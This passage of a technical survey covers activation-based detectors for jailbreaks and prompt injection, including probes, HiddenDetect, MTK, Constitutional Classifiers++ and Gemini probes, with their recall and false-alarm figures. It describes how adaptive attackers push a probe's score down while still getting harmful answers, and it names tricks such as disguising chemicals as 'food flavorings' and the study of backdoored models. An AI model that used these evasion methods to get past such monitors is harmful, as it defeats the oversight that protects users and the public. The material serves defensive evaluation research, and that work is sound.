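This equals the discriminability index d′ from earlier when both groups have the same spread. Making w longer multiplies the top and bottom by the same amount, so we can fix w · δ at 1 and look for the w with the smallest spread. Using a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint, the derivative of wᵀΣw − 2λ(w · δ) must be zero:

2Σw − 2λδ = 0

Σw = λδ

w ∝ Σ⁻¹δ

This direction is the linear discriminant, the corrected contrast vector that Marks and Tegmark used. Its separation is √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ). If the activations in both groups follow bell curves, no detector that uses the same activation can have higher recall at a given false positive rate.

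For example, suppose the group averages differ by 1 on each of two axes, so δ = (1, 1). Suppose also that the entries vary independently, with variance 1 on the first axis and 0.01 on the second. The discriminant is then (1/1, 1/0.01) = (1, 100).

| Direction | Gap between averages | Standard deviation | Separation | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference (1, 1) | 2 | √1.01 ≈ 1.005 | 1.99 | 0.92 | 37% |
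| Discriminant (1, 100) | 101 | √101 ≈ 10.05 | 10.05 | Nearly 1 | Nearly 100% |

The second axis separates the groups almost perfectly, but the mean difference gives the noisy first axis equal weight, which obscures that separation. A detector using the mean difference has an AUROC of 0.92, matching HiddenDetect's average on LLaVA, but with these bell curves it misses 63% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%.

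For steering, the mean difference can work better than the discriminant. If the harmless average is (0, 0), adding the mean difference moves it to the harmful average, (1, 1). Adding the discriminant, rescaled to the same length, moves it to (0.01, 1.41), which is four standard deviations past the harmful average on the second axis and almost unchanged on the first. If later layers respond mainly to the first axis, steering with the discriminant has little effect, even though it is a near-perfect detector.

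#### Why the correction can backfire

With 4,096 entries per activation, Σ contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers, too many to determine from a few hundred examples. An estimate from fewer than 4,096 examples has no inverse. The usual fix is to add a constant to each variance before inverting. A larger constant makes the result more like the mean difference. In the worked example, adding 0.1 to both variances gives a separation of 7.78, and adding 1 gives 2.92.

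The discriminant also gives more weight to consistent differences between the harmful and harmless examples, even if they are accidents of how someone collected the data. Suppose every harmless example ends in a question mark and no harmful one does, and this shifts a third entry by 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The mean difference gives that entry a weight of 0.1, while the discriminant gives it 0.1/0.0001 = 1,000, ten times the weight on the second axis.

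On similar examples, this makes the detector even better. But harmful requests that end in a question mark score 101 on average, almost exactly the halfway threshold of 100.5, so the detector misses about half of them. It also flags nearly half of the harmless prompts that lack a question mark. The change would hardly affect the mean difference.

### Detecting and steering on the same concepts

*AxBench* scores the same methods on steering and detection, so it tests how closely the two abilities are related. Its trained probes only matched the mean difference at detection, although the discriminant argument might suggest they would do better. This may be because each probe was trained on only 144 texts, with every token in a positive text treated as an example of the concept, even tokens such as "the".

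Wu and colleagues also tested prompting and the dictionary entries of sparse autoencoders. To detect a concept by prompting, they had a separate language model rate how strongly the concept was present. To steer by prompting, they had a language model write an instruction, which they placed before the user's request.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
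| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder entry, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder entry, chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The last two rows are the most direct evidence that better detection does not necessarily improve steering. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the entry that best detected each concept, the AUROC rose by 0.222 but the steering score fell slightly. Across the nine methods that *AxBench* scores on both tasks, the rank correlation between detection and steering scores is only 0.33.

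Prompting was by far the best way to steer, but the mean difference was slightly better at detecting concepts. The rating model could give only scores of 0, 1 or 2, which produces many ties and may have lowered its AUROC.

The test was fairly demanding because some of the negative texts used a related word in a different sense. But the concepts were things like the Golden Gate Bridge, and nobody had written the texts to hide them. When only about 1% of the texts contained the concept, the mean difference's average F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, fell from 0.92 to 0.75.

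### Predicting a property the model doesn't use

A direction can also predict a property perfectly and have no effect when added. Suppose one entry of the activation, x, controls whether the model refuses, and another entry, y, is a copy of x that no later layer uses. On ordinary prompts, y is as good a detector as x. But adding to y doesn't change the model's answer, so an attack that changes y but not x can evade a detector based on y without affecting that answer.

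*Ghost Hunt* (2026) may have found a real case. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Anthropic researchers had earlier shown that simple probes could catch models with such behaviours. Steering 16 backdoored models with a direction built from the questions in that work was no more effective than steering with random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, although a user looking for a backdoor wouldn't normally know the trigger.

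The failure shows why a direction's success as a detector is poor evidence that it can control the models' behavior. It doesn't prove that the models ignore the probe direction, since a different layer or a more complex intervention might have worked.

#### Neurons read and write different vectors

Single neurons make the difference between reading and steering unusually concrete. A neuron in a feedforward layer responds to patterns in the activation and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the strength of its response:

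h′ = h + a(h)w

Here a(h) is the neuron's response and w is its output vector. We can read a(h) to use the neuron as a detector, or add w to steer the model. The neuron can respond strongly to inputs about more than one subject.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the token "John" both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Because its output has the same meaning both times, the neuron could be a reasonable "John" steering vector. But if it were used to detect questions about password cracking, it would also flag the question about the Gospel.

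Such cases seem typical. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated inputs, but it added two unrelated concepts at once in only about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

In the companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons for both steering and detection. They chose the neurons using the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions, and estimates of their contribution to the output. The chosen neurons steered about as well as trained methods. These neurons detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

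The unrelated inputs may explain the weaker detection. Another possible explanation is that a trained classifier can combine evidence from the whole activation, while a neuron gives only a single number and was not trained to detect attacks. A neuron might still be a useful starting point for someone who has no labelled attacks.

### Training on several kinds of danger

A detector built from one kind of unsafe request may miss another. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill*, studied this for language models that plan tasks for household robots. They use "textual jailbreaks" for instructions that sound dangerous, such as "ignite the curtain", and "physical jailbreaks" for instructions that use harmless words but would be dangerous to carry out, such as "microwave an egg", although neither kind disguises a request to get past a refusal.

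Their detector, PRISM, is a logistic regression probe that reads the activation at the last token of the instruction. They trained it on both kinds of danger together, using 300 safe tasks, 113 textual cases and 187 physical ones. For comparison, they trained other probes on one kind and tested them on the other. The table gives the share of dangerous instructions each probe caught in four Qwen2.5 models:

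| Model | Textual probe on physical cases | Physical probe on textual cases | PRISM on textual cases | PRISM on physical cases | PRISM's false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 19.8% | 68.1% | 93.8% | 81.3% | 13.7% |
| 7B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 96.5% | 82.4% | 13.7% |
| 14B | 32.6% | 72.6% | 97.3% | 79.1% | 11.7% |
| 32B | 31.6% | 85.0% | 96.5% | 81.8% | 12.0% |

The very large improvement on physical cases would be smaller if the probes had been compared at the same false positive rate. PRISM flagged 12–14% of safe tasks, while every probe trained on one kind of danger flagged exactly 0%, possibly because the safe tasks in that test were also in its training data. If the textual probe were allowed to flag as many safe tasks as PRISM does, it would catch more physical cases.

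Another result for the 3B model suggests that adding a second direction accounted for only part of the improvement. The detector misclassified 163 of the 600 tasks with a threshold on the mean difference for textual cases, and 159 with a threshold on the mean difference for physical cases. Combining the two scores reduced this to 148. PRISM, which can weight every entry of the activation separately, made about 83 errors. We would expect this further reduction from the discriminant argument if some entries are noisier than others.

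The weights of such a probe are unstable, however. When Wang and colleagues randomly split the unsafe examples and trained a probe on each part, the two sets of weights were 60 degrees apart on average, even though both probes had the same target. The probes for textual and physical danger were 76 degrees apart, so the two kinds of danger do differ, but by less than that angle alone suggests. The mean differences for the two kinds were 49 degrees apart.

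#### Choosing the layer

Wang and colleagues chose PRISM's layer by running five-fold cross-validation at every layer and keeping the one with the highest average accuracy. Five-fold cross-validation splits the examples into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. The chosen layers were 27 of 36 in the 3B model, 20 of 28 in the 7B, 26 of 48 in the 14B and 41 of 64 in the 32B, which range from just over half to three-quarters of the way through.

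The accuracy at the chosen layer is biased slightly upward, because the layer was chosen using the same test parts. Nested cross-validation avoids this by choosing the layer separately within each set of four training parts and using the fifth part only for the final score.

#### What the probe picks up

A classifier that used only word counts caught 70.1% of the physical cases and 94.7% of the textual ones, with a false positive rate of 19.7%. PRISM therefore improved on it mainly by catching more physical cases and raising fewer false alarms. Asking the 3B model directly whether each task was safe caught 86.6% of physical cases but flagged 27.3% of safe tasks. At that same false positive rate, PRISM caught 91.4%, but a statistical test found no clear difference in overall accuracy between the two methods.

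Wang and colleagues built 10,000 instructions in which the danger depended on the combination of an object and a place, to rule out clues from individual words. For example, a metal fork is dangerous in a microwave, but it is safe in a drawer, and many other objects are safe in a microwave. Word counts did no better than chance on these instructions, with an AUROC of 0.497, while a probe on the 3B model reached 0.905.

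Much of that score came from memorising combinations. Different sentences about the same combination, such as a fork and a microwave, appeared in both the training and test sets, and a probe trained on arbitrary labels for each combination still reached 0.735. When Wang and colleagues kept every test combination out of training, the real probe's AUROC fell to 0.718 and the arbitrary-label probe's fell to 0.398. On 2,000 of these instructions, the real probe averaged 67% accuracy across safe and unsafe cases, compared with 54–58% for Qwen2.5 models that answered the question directly. The activations contain some information about physical danger that the models' answers don't reflect, but the probe flagged 35% of the safe instructions.

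## Testing the detector on new prompts and against attackers

The probe for physical danger did much worse on test prompts with new combinations of objects and places. A test plan should therefore use prompts that differ increasingly from the examples used to build the detector.

### A test plan in five stages

| Stage | What is new | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Held-out prompts | Only the prompts, which come from the same source | Recall is well below its level on the training examples |
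| 2. New sources | The writer, format or collection | Recall collapses or false alarms jump, although the subject matter is similar |
| 3. Harmless lookalikes | Alarming words in harmless requests | The detector flags a shop owner who asks how to spot shoplifters |
| 4. Unseen attack types | Kinds of attack absent from the training data | The average looks good, but some types get through almost every time |
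| 5. Adaptive attackers | Someone who knows the detector | Recall collapses while the attacks still produce forbidden answers |

The researcher should freeze the direction, layer, token and threshold before the first stage and keep them to the end. Reporting AUROC as well as recall and the false positive rate helps to show whether a failure comes from the direction or only from the threshold. In the earlier example with average scores of 1 for harmless prompts and 4 for harmful ones, a threshold of 3.33 gave 75% recall at a 1% false positive rate. Suppose every prompt from a new source scores 1 point higher. Recall rises to 95%, but the false positive rate rises to 9%. The AUROC is still 0.98, so the direction still separates harmful prompts from harmless ones and only the threshold needs to change.

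If the harmless prompts still average 1 but the harmful ones average only 2, recall falls to 9% and the AUROC to 0.76. Lowering the threshold would catch more attacks but also flag many more harmless prompts.

In each test, comparing the detector with a classifier that uses only word counts shows whether the test requires activations. For attacks, the researcher also needs to know how often they succeed without the detector, because blocking a prompt that the model would have refused anyway achieves little.

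### New sources: wording or harm?

A detector can pass the first stage almost perfectly and collapse at the second. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Their harmless examples came from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and their harmful examples from either BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions. On held-out prompts from the same sources, every probe was at least 98.8% accurate. They then tested the probes on harmless prompts from Dolly and harmful ones from HarmBench and AdvBench. These are some of the results:

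| Model | Harmful training examples | Dolly prompts flagged | HarmBench recall | AdvBench recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTails | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BeaverTails | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

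In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones. Changing the threshold is unlikely to fix this, because the probe ranks the prompts so poorly in these cases.

Grammar may explain much of the collapse, because ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe that had learned to tell questions from instructions would do very well on held-out prompts, miss most of HarmBench and flag some of the questions in Dolly.

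Wang and colleagues ran several controls to find out what the probes had learned. In one, they trained classifiers on counts of words and short phrases. These classifiers were 84–100% accurate on held-out prompts, and usually above 95%, so a probe's success in the first stage didn't show that it had learned anything beyond vocabulary.

They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in each prompt while keeping its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probe for Llama 3.1 8B flagged 79% of the harmless rewrites of AdvBench prompts, but only 4% after GPT-4o also changed their phrasing. The probes also failed the third stage, flagging 40–80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

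The rewriting test has two weaknesses. GPT-4o was instructed to choose substitutes that sounded or looked like the originals, so some rewrites may be odd sentences that still hint at the harmful version. A probe that treats all unfamiliar phrasing as harmless would also pass the second half of the test. Rephrasing the harmful originals would be more informative, because a probe that recognises harm should still flag the rephrased versions.

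Changing the layer or the classifier type did not solve the problem, nor did using models without chat training. Wang and colleagues conclude that superficial learning is inherent to probing. But in the tests on new sources and rewrites, the harmless training examples were always ordinary instructions, so nothing in that data penalised a probe for relying on phrasing. The models also had the relevant information. When asked directly whether prompts were safe, three of them classified at least 96.5% correctly in each of four datasets.

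A better contrast might capture that information. Ball and colleagues, for example, made their harmfulness vector from harmful questions and harmless rewrites with nearly the same wording. A probe trained on such pairs would convincingly answer *False Sense of Security* if it kept its recall and false positive rate on sources left out of training.

More varied training data may also help. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested detectors for jailbreaks and prompt injections by holding out one whole dataset at a time from training. Probes on activations had an AUROC of 0.912 on the held-out datasets, compared with 0.838 for probes on sparse autoencoder entries. AUROC is not directly comparable with accuracy at a fixed threshold, but these scores make a complete failure to generalise unlikely.

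Training on varied prompts does not prevent every failure, however. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained probes on about 168,000 prompts from 29 datasets and reached an AUROC of 0.998 on held-out prompts from the same mix, but they found that ordinary typos could still make the probes fail.

### One probe from plain requests to attacks

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested two linear probes on Vicuna 7B in most of these stages. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of 805 general instructions. Their main test used JailbreakBench, which pairs 100 harmful prompts with harmless counterparts. They also used harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, taken from OR-Bench.

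| Test | Middle-layer probe | Early-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, harmful and harmless prompts from JailbreakBench | 0.933 | 0.643 |
| AUROC, two harmless sources | 0.792 | 0.866 |
| Plain harmful prompts blocked | 89% | 21% |
| Adaptive attacks blocked | 0% | 0% |
| Harmless prompts blocked, calibration source | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Harmless prompts blocked, JailbreakBench | 26% | 7% |
| Harmless prompts blocked, OR-Bench | 15% | 1% |

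Comparing prompts from two harmless sources is an easy way to check whether a probe detects only harm. Such a probe should score about 0.5, since neither source contains anything harmful. The early-layer probe separated these two sources better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, so it was largely detecting topic or style. The middle-layer probe detected harm much better, but its score also depended on the source of the prompts.

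That dependence may help explain why the threshold worked so badly elsewhere. The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts, but it also blocked 26% of their harmless counterparts, far more than a developer would have expected after checking only the calibration source. If the scores followed bell curves with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.933 would correspond to only about 42% recall at a 1% false positive rate.

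The probe also added less protection than the 89% implies, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. Without any safeguard, Vicuna gave harmful answers to only 7% of the plain prompts, and the probe reduced this to 3%.

#### Three hundred attacks, none blocked

Attackers who knew about the middle-layer probe then made three attempts at each of the 100 harmful requests. The probe blocked none of the 300 resulting prompts, which scored 66.4 points lower on average than the plain versions. The highest score was −10.5, below the threshold of −5.2. The attacks produced harmful answers 73% of the time, compared with 74% with no safeguard.

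The attackers hardly needed to know about the probe to get past it. In one run, Alotaibi and Ahmed took prompts that had been aimed at the unprotected model and tested them with the probe in place. The prompts succeeded 76% of the time without the probe and 75% with it. The probe had therefore already failed on an unseen type of attack, so we can learn little from the 0% recall about how much the attackers gained by adapting to the probe.

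On Llama 2 7B, which refuses more readily, the probe blocked 48 of 100 attack prompts, but the model's own resistance probably accounts for most of this apparent success. In all 48 cases, the attackers had failed to find a prompt that passed the probe, and only one of the same requests had produced a harmful answer when the model was unprotected.

A separate guard model, an 8-billion-parameter language model trained to classify prompts and answers, did much better and cut the attacks' success rate on Vicuna to 3%. A second kind of attack raised that rate to 19%, although it tried only about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts. A strong result against one adaptive attacker may therefore not hold against another.

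### When knowing the detector makes the difference

Zhang and colleagues first tested HiddenDetect, the refusal detector described earlier, on ten existing kinds of jailbreak. Its average AUROC was 0.895 on Vicuna 7B but only 0.584 on Llama 3 8B. For one kind of attack on Llama 3, the AUROC was 0.088, so harmless prompts nearly always scored higher than the attacks. We would expect this if a jailbreak suppresses refusal.

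They then gave attackers full access to the model and to the detector. The researchers aimed for a 5% false positive rate and repeated the test with three other detectors that use a model's internal signals:

| Detector | What it uses | Recall on Llama 2 7B | Recall on Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | Similarity to a refusal direction across several layers | 4% | 0% |
| HSF | A small neural classifier on the last layer | 28% | 0% |
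| SaP | Several directions and thresholds at one layer | 0% | 0% |
| GradSafe | Gradients | 12% | 0% |

The attacks still produced harmful answers 57–81% of the time on Llama 2 and 81–92% on Vicuna. HiddenDetect had caught 83% of attacks of the same basic type when the attackers ignored it, so adapting to it made a large difference in this case.

SaP checks several directions at once, which should make it harder to evade than a single projection score, but the attackers still found prompts that passed every check.

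### Detecting prompt injection

A prompt injection may contain nothing harmful, so it needs its own detector. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a customer-service assistant that receives instructions to abandon its role. Most of the experiments used Qwen3 4B, which has 36 layers.

They first looked for the layers that affect whether the model obeys the injection. In runs where it obeyed, they replaced the activation at the prompt's last token with the average from runs where it had resisted. This had little effect up to layer 18, but at layer 24 it stopped the model from obeying in about 90% of cases. Random changes of the same size had a much smaller effect.

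A linear classifier was more robust to changes in vocabulary and spelling at layer 24 than at layer 1. At layer 1, it separated injections from ordinary questions perfectly, but its AUROC was only 0.888 when the harmless questions used vocabulary typical of injections. On the same test, the AUROC was 0.993 at layer 24 and 0.892 at layer 36. With altered spelling, recall was 13% at layer 1 and 100% at layer 24.

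Wen and colleagues take this as evidence that the layer with the most influence on behaviour is also the best for detection. The comparison covers only three layers, two of them at the ends of the network, so other layers might work just as well. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* found that the best layers for detection and steering can differ.

#### Against a text classifier and an attacker

On the same difficult questions, a ready-made text classifier had an AUROC of 0.709. This comparison favours the activation probe because it was trained on the study's own customer-service prompts. A text classifier trained on the same prompts would be a fairer test of whether activations help.

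An attacker who knew the probe then added text that lowered its score while the model continued to obey the injection. The table gives recall at a 5% false positive rate:

| Detector | Ordinary injections | Attack aimed at the activation probe |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 1.000 | 0.475 |
| Text classifier | 0.625 | 0.600 |

The text classifier barely moved, but this doesn't show that it is robust, because nobody was trying to evade it. What the result does show is that an attack on one detector need not transfer to another. If the two detectors' misses were independent, flagging a prompt when either one objected would catch about 79% of the attacks:

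1 − (1 − 0.475) × (1 − 0.600) = 0.79

An attacker who knew about both detectors could target them together, and each detector would add its own false alarms. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked combinations of safeguards directly and compared the results with predictions from testing each safeguard separately. In all five combinations where the comparison was informative, the attacks succeeded 7–10 percentage points more often than predicted.

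Wen and colleagues also tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Their probes perfectly distinguished tool results containing an injection from matched results without one. Predicting whether the agent would obey the injection was much harder, with AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.54 on two small benchmarks. A probe that detects injections may be enough for a developer who wants to block them, but it would be a poor predictor of which injections work.

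### Reading activations while the model answers

One proposed remedy is to wait until the model starts its answer before running the detector, because a prompt can look harmless at its last token even when the answer is harmful. Chua and colleagues found some support for this approach. Their harmfulness measure rose during the reply in all three kinds of jailbreak they tested.

Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, argues on theoretical grounds that if a defence acts only when an activation at one layer lies outside a region typical of harmless prompts, it will miss any attack that stays inside that region, however well it handles other attacks. Mitra therefore proposes a probe that averages the activations at the first few tokens of the answer and stops the model if its score is too high.

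The weakness is real, but the argument doesn't show that reading activations during the answer would fix it, because an attack could keep those activations inside the harmless region too. The change helps only if it is harder to keep activations in that region while the model writes a harmful answer than while it processes the prompt, and this has to be tested.

Mitra ran experiments, but added a note in November 2026 that errors in the evaluation code leave the results unsupported. The proposal therefore still lacks reliable evidence of its own. The proposed probe also reads only the first few tokens, so it doesn't check the rest of the answer.

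### Following a prompt through the layers

Zhang and colleagues propose a different remedy, called Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK). It compares each new prompt with a fixed collection of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts:

1. At every layer, MTK ranks all 1,600 reference prompts by how close their activations are to the new prompt's activation.
2. It finds the ten closest harmless prompts and averages their positions in the ranking.
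3. It lists these averages from the first layer to the last.
4. An outlier detector, fitted only to lists from harmless prompts, flags the new prompt if its list is unusual.

If the ten closest reference prompts are all harmless, their average position is 5.5. If 40 harmful prompts are closer than any harmless one, the average position of the ten closest harmless prompts is at least 45.5. Harmless prompts tend to have low averages at every layer. Jailbreaks are often close to harmful prompts in the earlier layers and move towards harmless ones later, so a detector that uses only a late layer could miss them.

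MTK needs no examples of jailbreaks. Across the ten attack types and four models, its AUROC averaged 0.940, and the lowest for any combination was 0.835. Against adaptive attackers, its recall was 76% on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna, far higher than that of the other four detectors.

#### How strong the evidence for MTK is

The adaptive attackers faced a harder task with MTK than with the other detectors because a ranking has no useful gradient. They had to use approximations instead of optimising the detector's score directly. Zhang and colleagues tried three approximations and acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist. The result is encouraging, but it might partly reflect weaker attacks.

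The estimate of how often an attack both evades MTK and produces a harmful answer also assumes that these two outcomes are independent. It is the attack's success rate multiplied by the share of prompts that MTK misses, which comes to 17% on Llama 2. The true figure could be as high as 24% if every prompt that evaded MTK also produced a harmful answer. Across all the settings tested on Llama 2, the highest estimate was 19%, and its upper limit is 38%.

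MTK flagged 2% of harmless lookalikes, compared with 6% for HiddenDetect and 32% for HSF. A quarter of MTK's harmless reference prompts came from OR-Bench, which also supplied the lookalikes for the test. Adding such prompts to HiddenDetect's data reduced its rate to 4%, so they explain some of the difference between it and MTK, but probably not all of it. Some of MTK's harmful reference prompts came from AdvBench, which also supplied the requests used to build the test attacks. When Zhang and colleagues varied the sources of the reference prompts, MTK's AUROC averaged 0.880.

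The most serious practical limit appears at low false positive rates. The table applies MTK's recall against a non-adaptive attack to 10,000 prompts, of which ten are attacks:

| False positive rate | Recall | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93% | About 9 | About 500 |
| 1% | 74% | About 7 | About 100 |
| 0.1% | 19% | About 2 | About 10 |

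## Running activation detectors in a deployed system

Attacks make up a tiny share of the requests a popular chatbot receives. Suppose 100 requests in a million are attacks, and a detector has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It would catch 95 attacks and raise 9,999 false alarms, so less than 1% of the requests it flags would be attacks. Refusing every flagged request would turn away about 105 harmless requests for each attack stopped.

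A second, more expensive check can help if it runs only on the flagged requests. The table assumes that this check also has 95% recall and, except in the third row, a 1% false positive rate:

| System | Attacks caught | False alarms | Flags that are real | Requests needing the second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 0 |
| Second check, independent errors | 90 | 100 | 47% | 10,094 |
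| Second check that repeats 10% of the false alarms | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | 10,094 |
| Looser detector (99% recall, 5% false positives), independent second check | 94 | 500 | 16% | 50,094 |

The third row is probably more realistic than the second, because if a shop owner's question about shoplifting methods triggers one detector, it is more likely than a random request to trigger another. In the last row, the provider escalates flagged requests to a second check instead of refusing them. This allows a much lower first threshold, so fewer attacks get past it, but the second check has five times as much work.

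False alarms also add up over a long session, as they do over the tokens of a long prompt. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tested detectors on 6,282 sessions with AI agents and set thresholds by session, because a single false flag can interrupt harmless work.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a staged system for Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The system looks for jailbreaks aimed at getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

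Anthropic's previous system used one text classifier for prompts and another for replies. Attackers got past it by scattering a harmful question through code, or by having the model call chemicals "food flavorings" in its reply. Reading the prompt and reply together made such tricks easier to spot, but required a larger classifier that increased compute by 50%. Cunningham and colleagues used activation probes to reduce the compute needed.

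#### What the probe reads

At every token, the probe joins the activations from all the model's layers into one list and computes their weighted sum. Probes that used fewer layers missed more attacks.

One odd token could trigger a false alarm, so the probe averages its scores across tokens. Suppose the threshold is 3 and the average covers four tokens. Scores of 0, 0, 8 and 0 average 2 and do not trigger a flag, while four scores of 4 do. Cunningham and colleagues averaged over 16 tokens in training. In deployment, the probe keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, which requires storing only one number.

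The training labels cover whole exchanges, but the probe has to work while the model is still writing. A harmful exchange can open with the same innocent sentences as a harmless one, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving those sentences a low score. The training therefore weights each token's error in proportion to the exponential of its averaged score. If two positions score −2 and 3, they get 0.7% and 99.3% of the weight, so a low-scoring innocent opening hardly counts. In a harmless exchange, the same rule heavily penalises any confident false alarm.

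#### Results on stored attacks

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges by red-teamers, people who try to break a system to find its weaknesses. None of these red-teamers had contributed training data. The researchers set each classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the best probe. It performed nearly as well as a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and better than a text classifier about a third of that size. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, a weakness that can go unnoticed when the threshold is set on general conversations.

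The probe also takes far less computation to run. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone, and more than averaging the scores of the two text classifiers. The probe's and the Haiku classifier's rankings of the attacks were also less correlated than the two text classifiers' rankings. The probe therefore seems to add information that a second text classifier doesn't. But the correlation covers all the attacks, so it doesn't directly measure how often the probe and the text classifier miss the same ones. Cunningham and colleagues used the test attacks to choose the weights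 for the average, although equal weights did almost as well.

#### Results on live traffic

In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. During a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the system marked 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal, so more than 99% of escalated exchanges went through.

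The next table compares this system with its predecessors. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
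| One text classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses less than one-fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that using it to protect Claude Opus 4 would add about 1% to the model's compute.

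The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the 0.38% published for its original system in 2025. The drop from the 0.073% in the table is only 32%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. These rates also count refusals of any real attacks, so they aren't quite false positive rates.

The evidence that the probe made the system more robust is also weak, because serious vulnerabilities are so rare. At the rate found for the two text classifiers, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, with about a 48% chance of one or none. The probe clearly reduced the compute the system needs, but the system may be no harder to break.

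No red-teamer found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all eight questions. Nobody found one against the two text classifiers during their official test either, but experts outside the programme later broke them with automated tools and considerable effort. Anthropic argues that internal representations are much harder to manipulate than a model's output. However, the red-teamers had only ordinary access to the protected model, so this test provides little evidence about attackers with full access, who could evade the single-layer detectors described earlier.

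### Probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) is about detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. False alarms are hard to avoid here because security professionals ask similar questions for legitimate reasons. The work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

The probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes the prompt. Kramár and colleagues trained most of them on 3,175 examples, nearly all short, then tested them on several kinds of unfamiliar data. The table compares the simplest probe, the one they selected for further experiments, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt telling it to classify the request:

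| Test | Linear probe, averaged over tokens | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
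| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless short security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless multi-turn security chats flagged | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |

The linear probe's performance dropped most on long prompts. These prompts were mostly code, and the ordinary ones averaged over 900,000 tokens. A 100-token harmful request would make up about 0.01% of such a prompt, so it would barely change an average over all the tokens.

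The selected probe instead scores a prompt by its most suspicious short passage. It passes each activation through a small neural network, computes a weighted average over every ten-token window, and uses the highest average. This reduced the share of long attacks missed to 3% without any long training examples. A different probe trained on long prompts missed only 1.3%, but training it cost 22 times as much.

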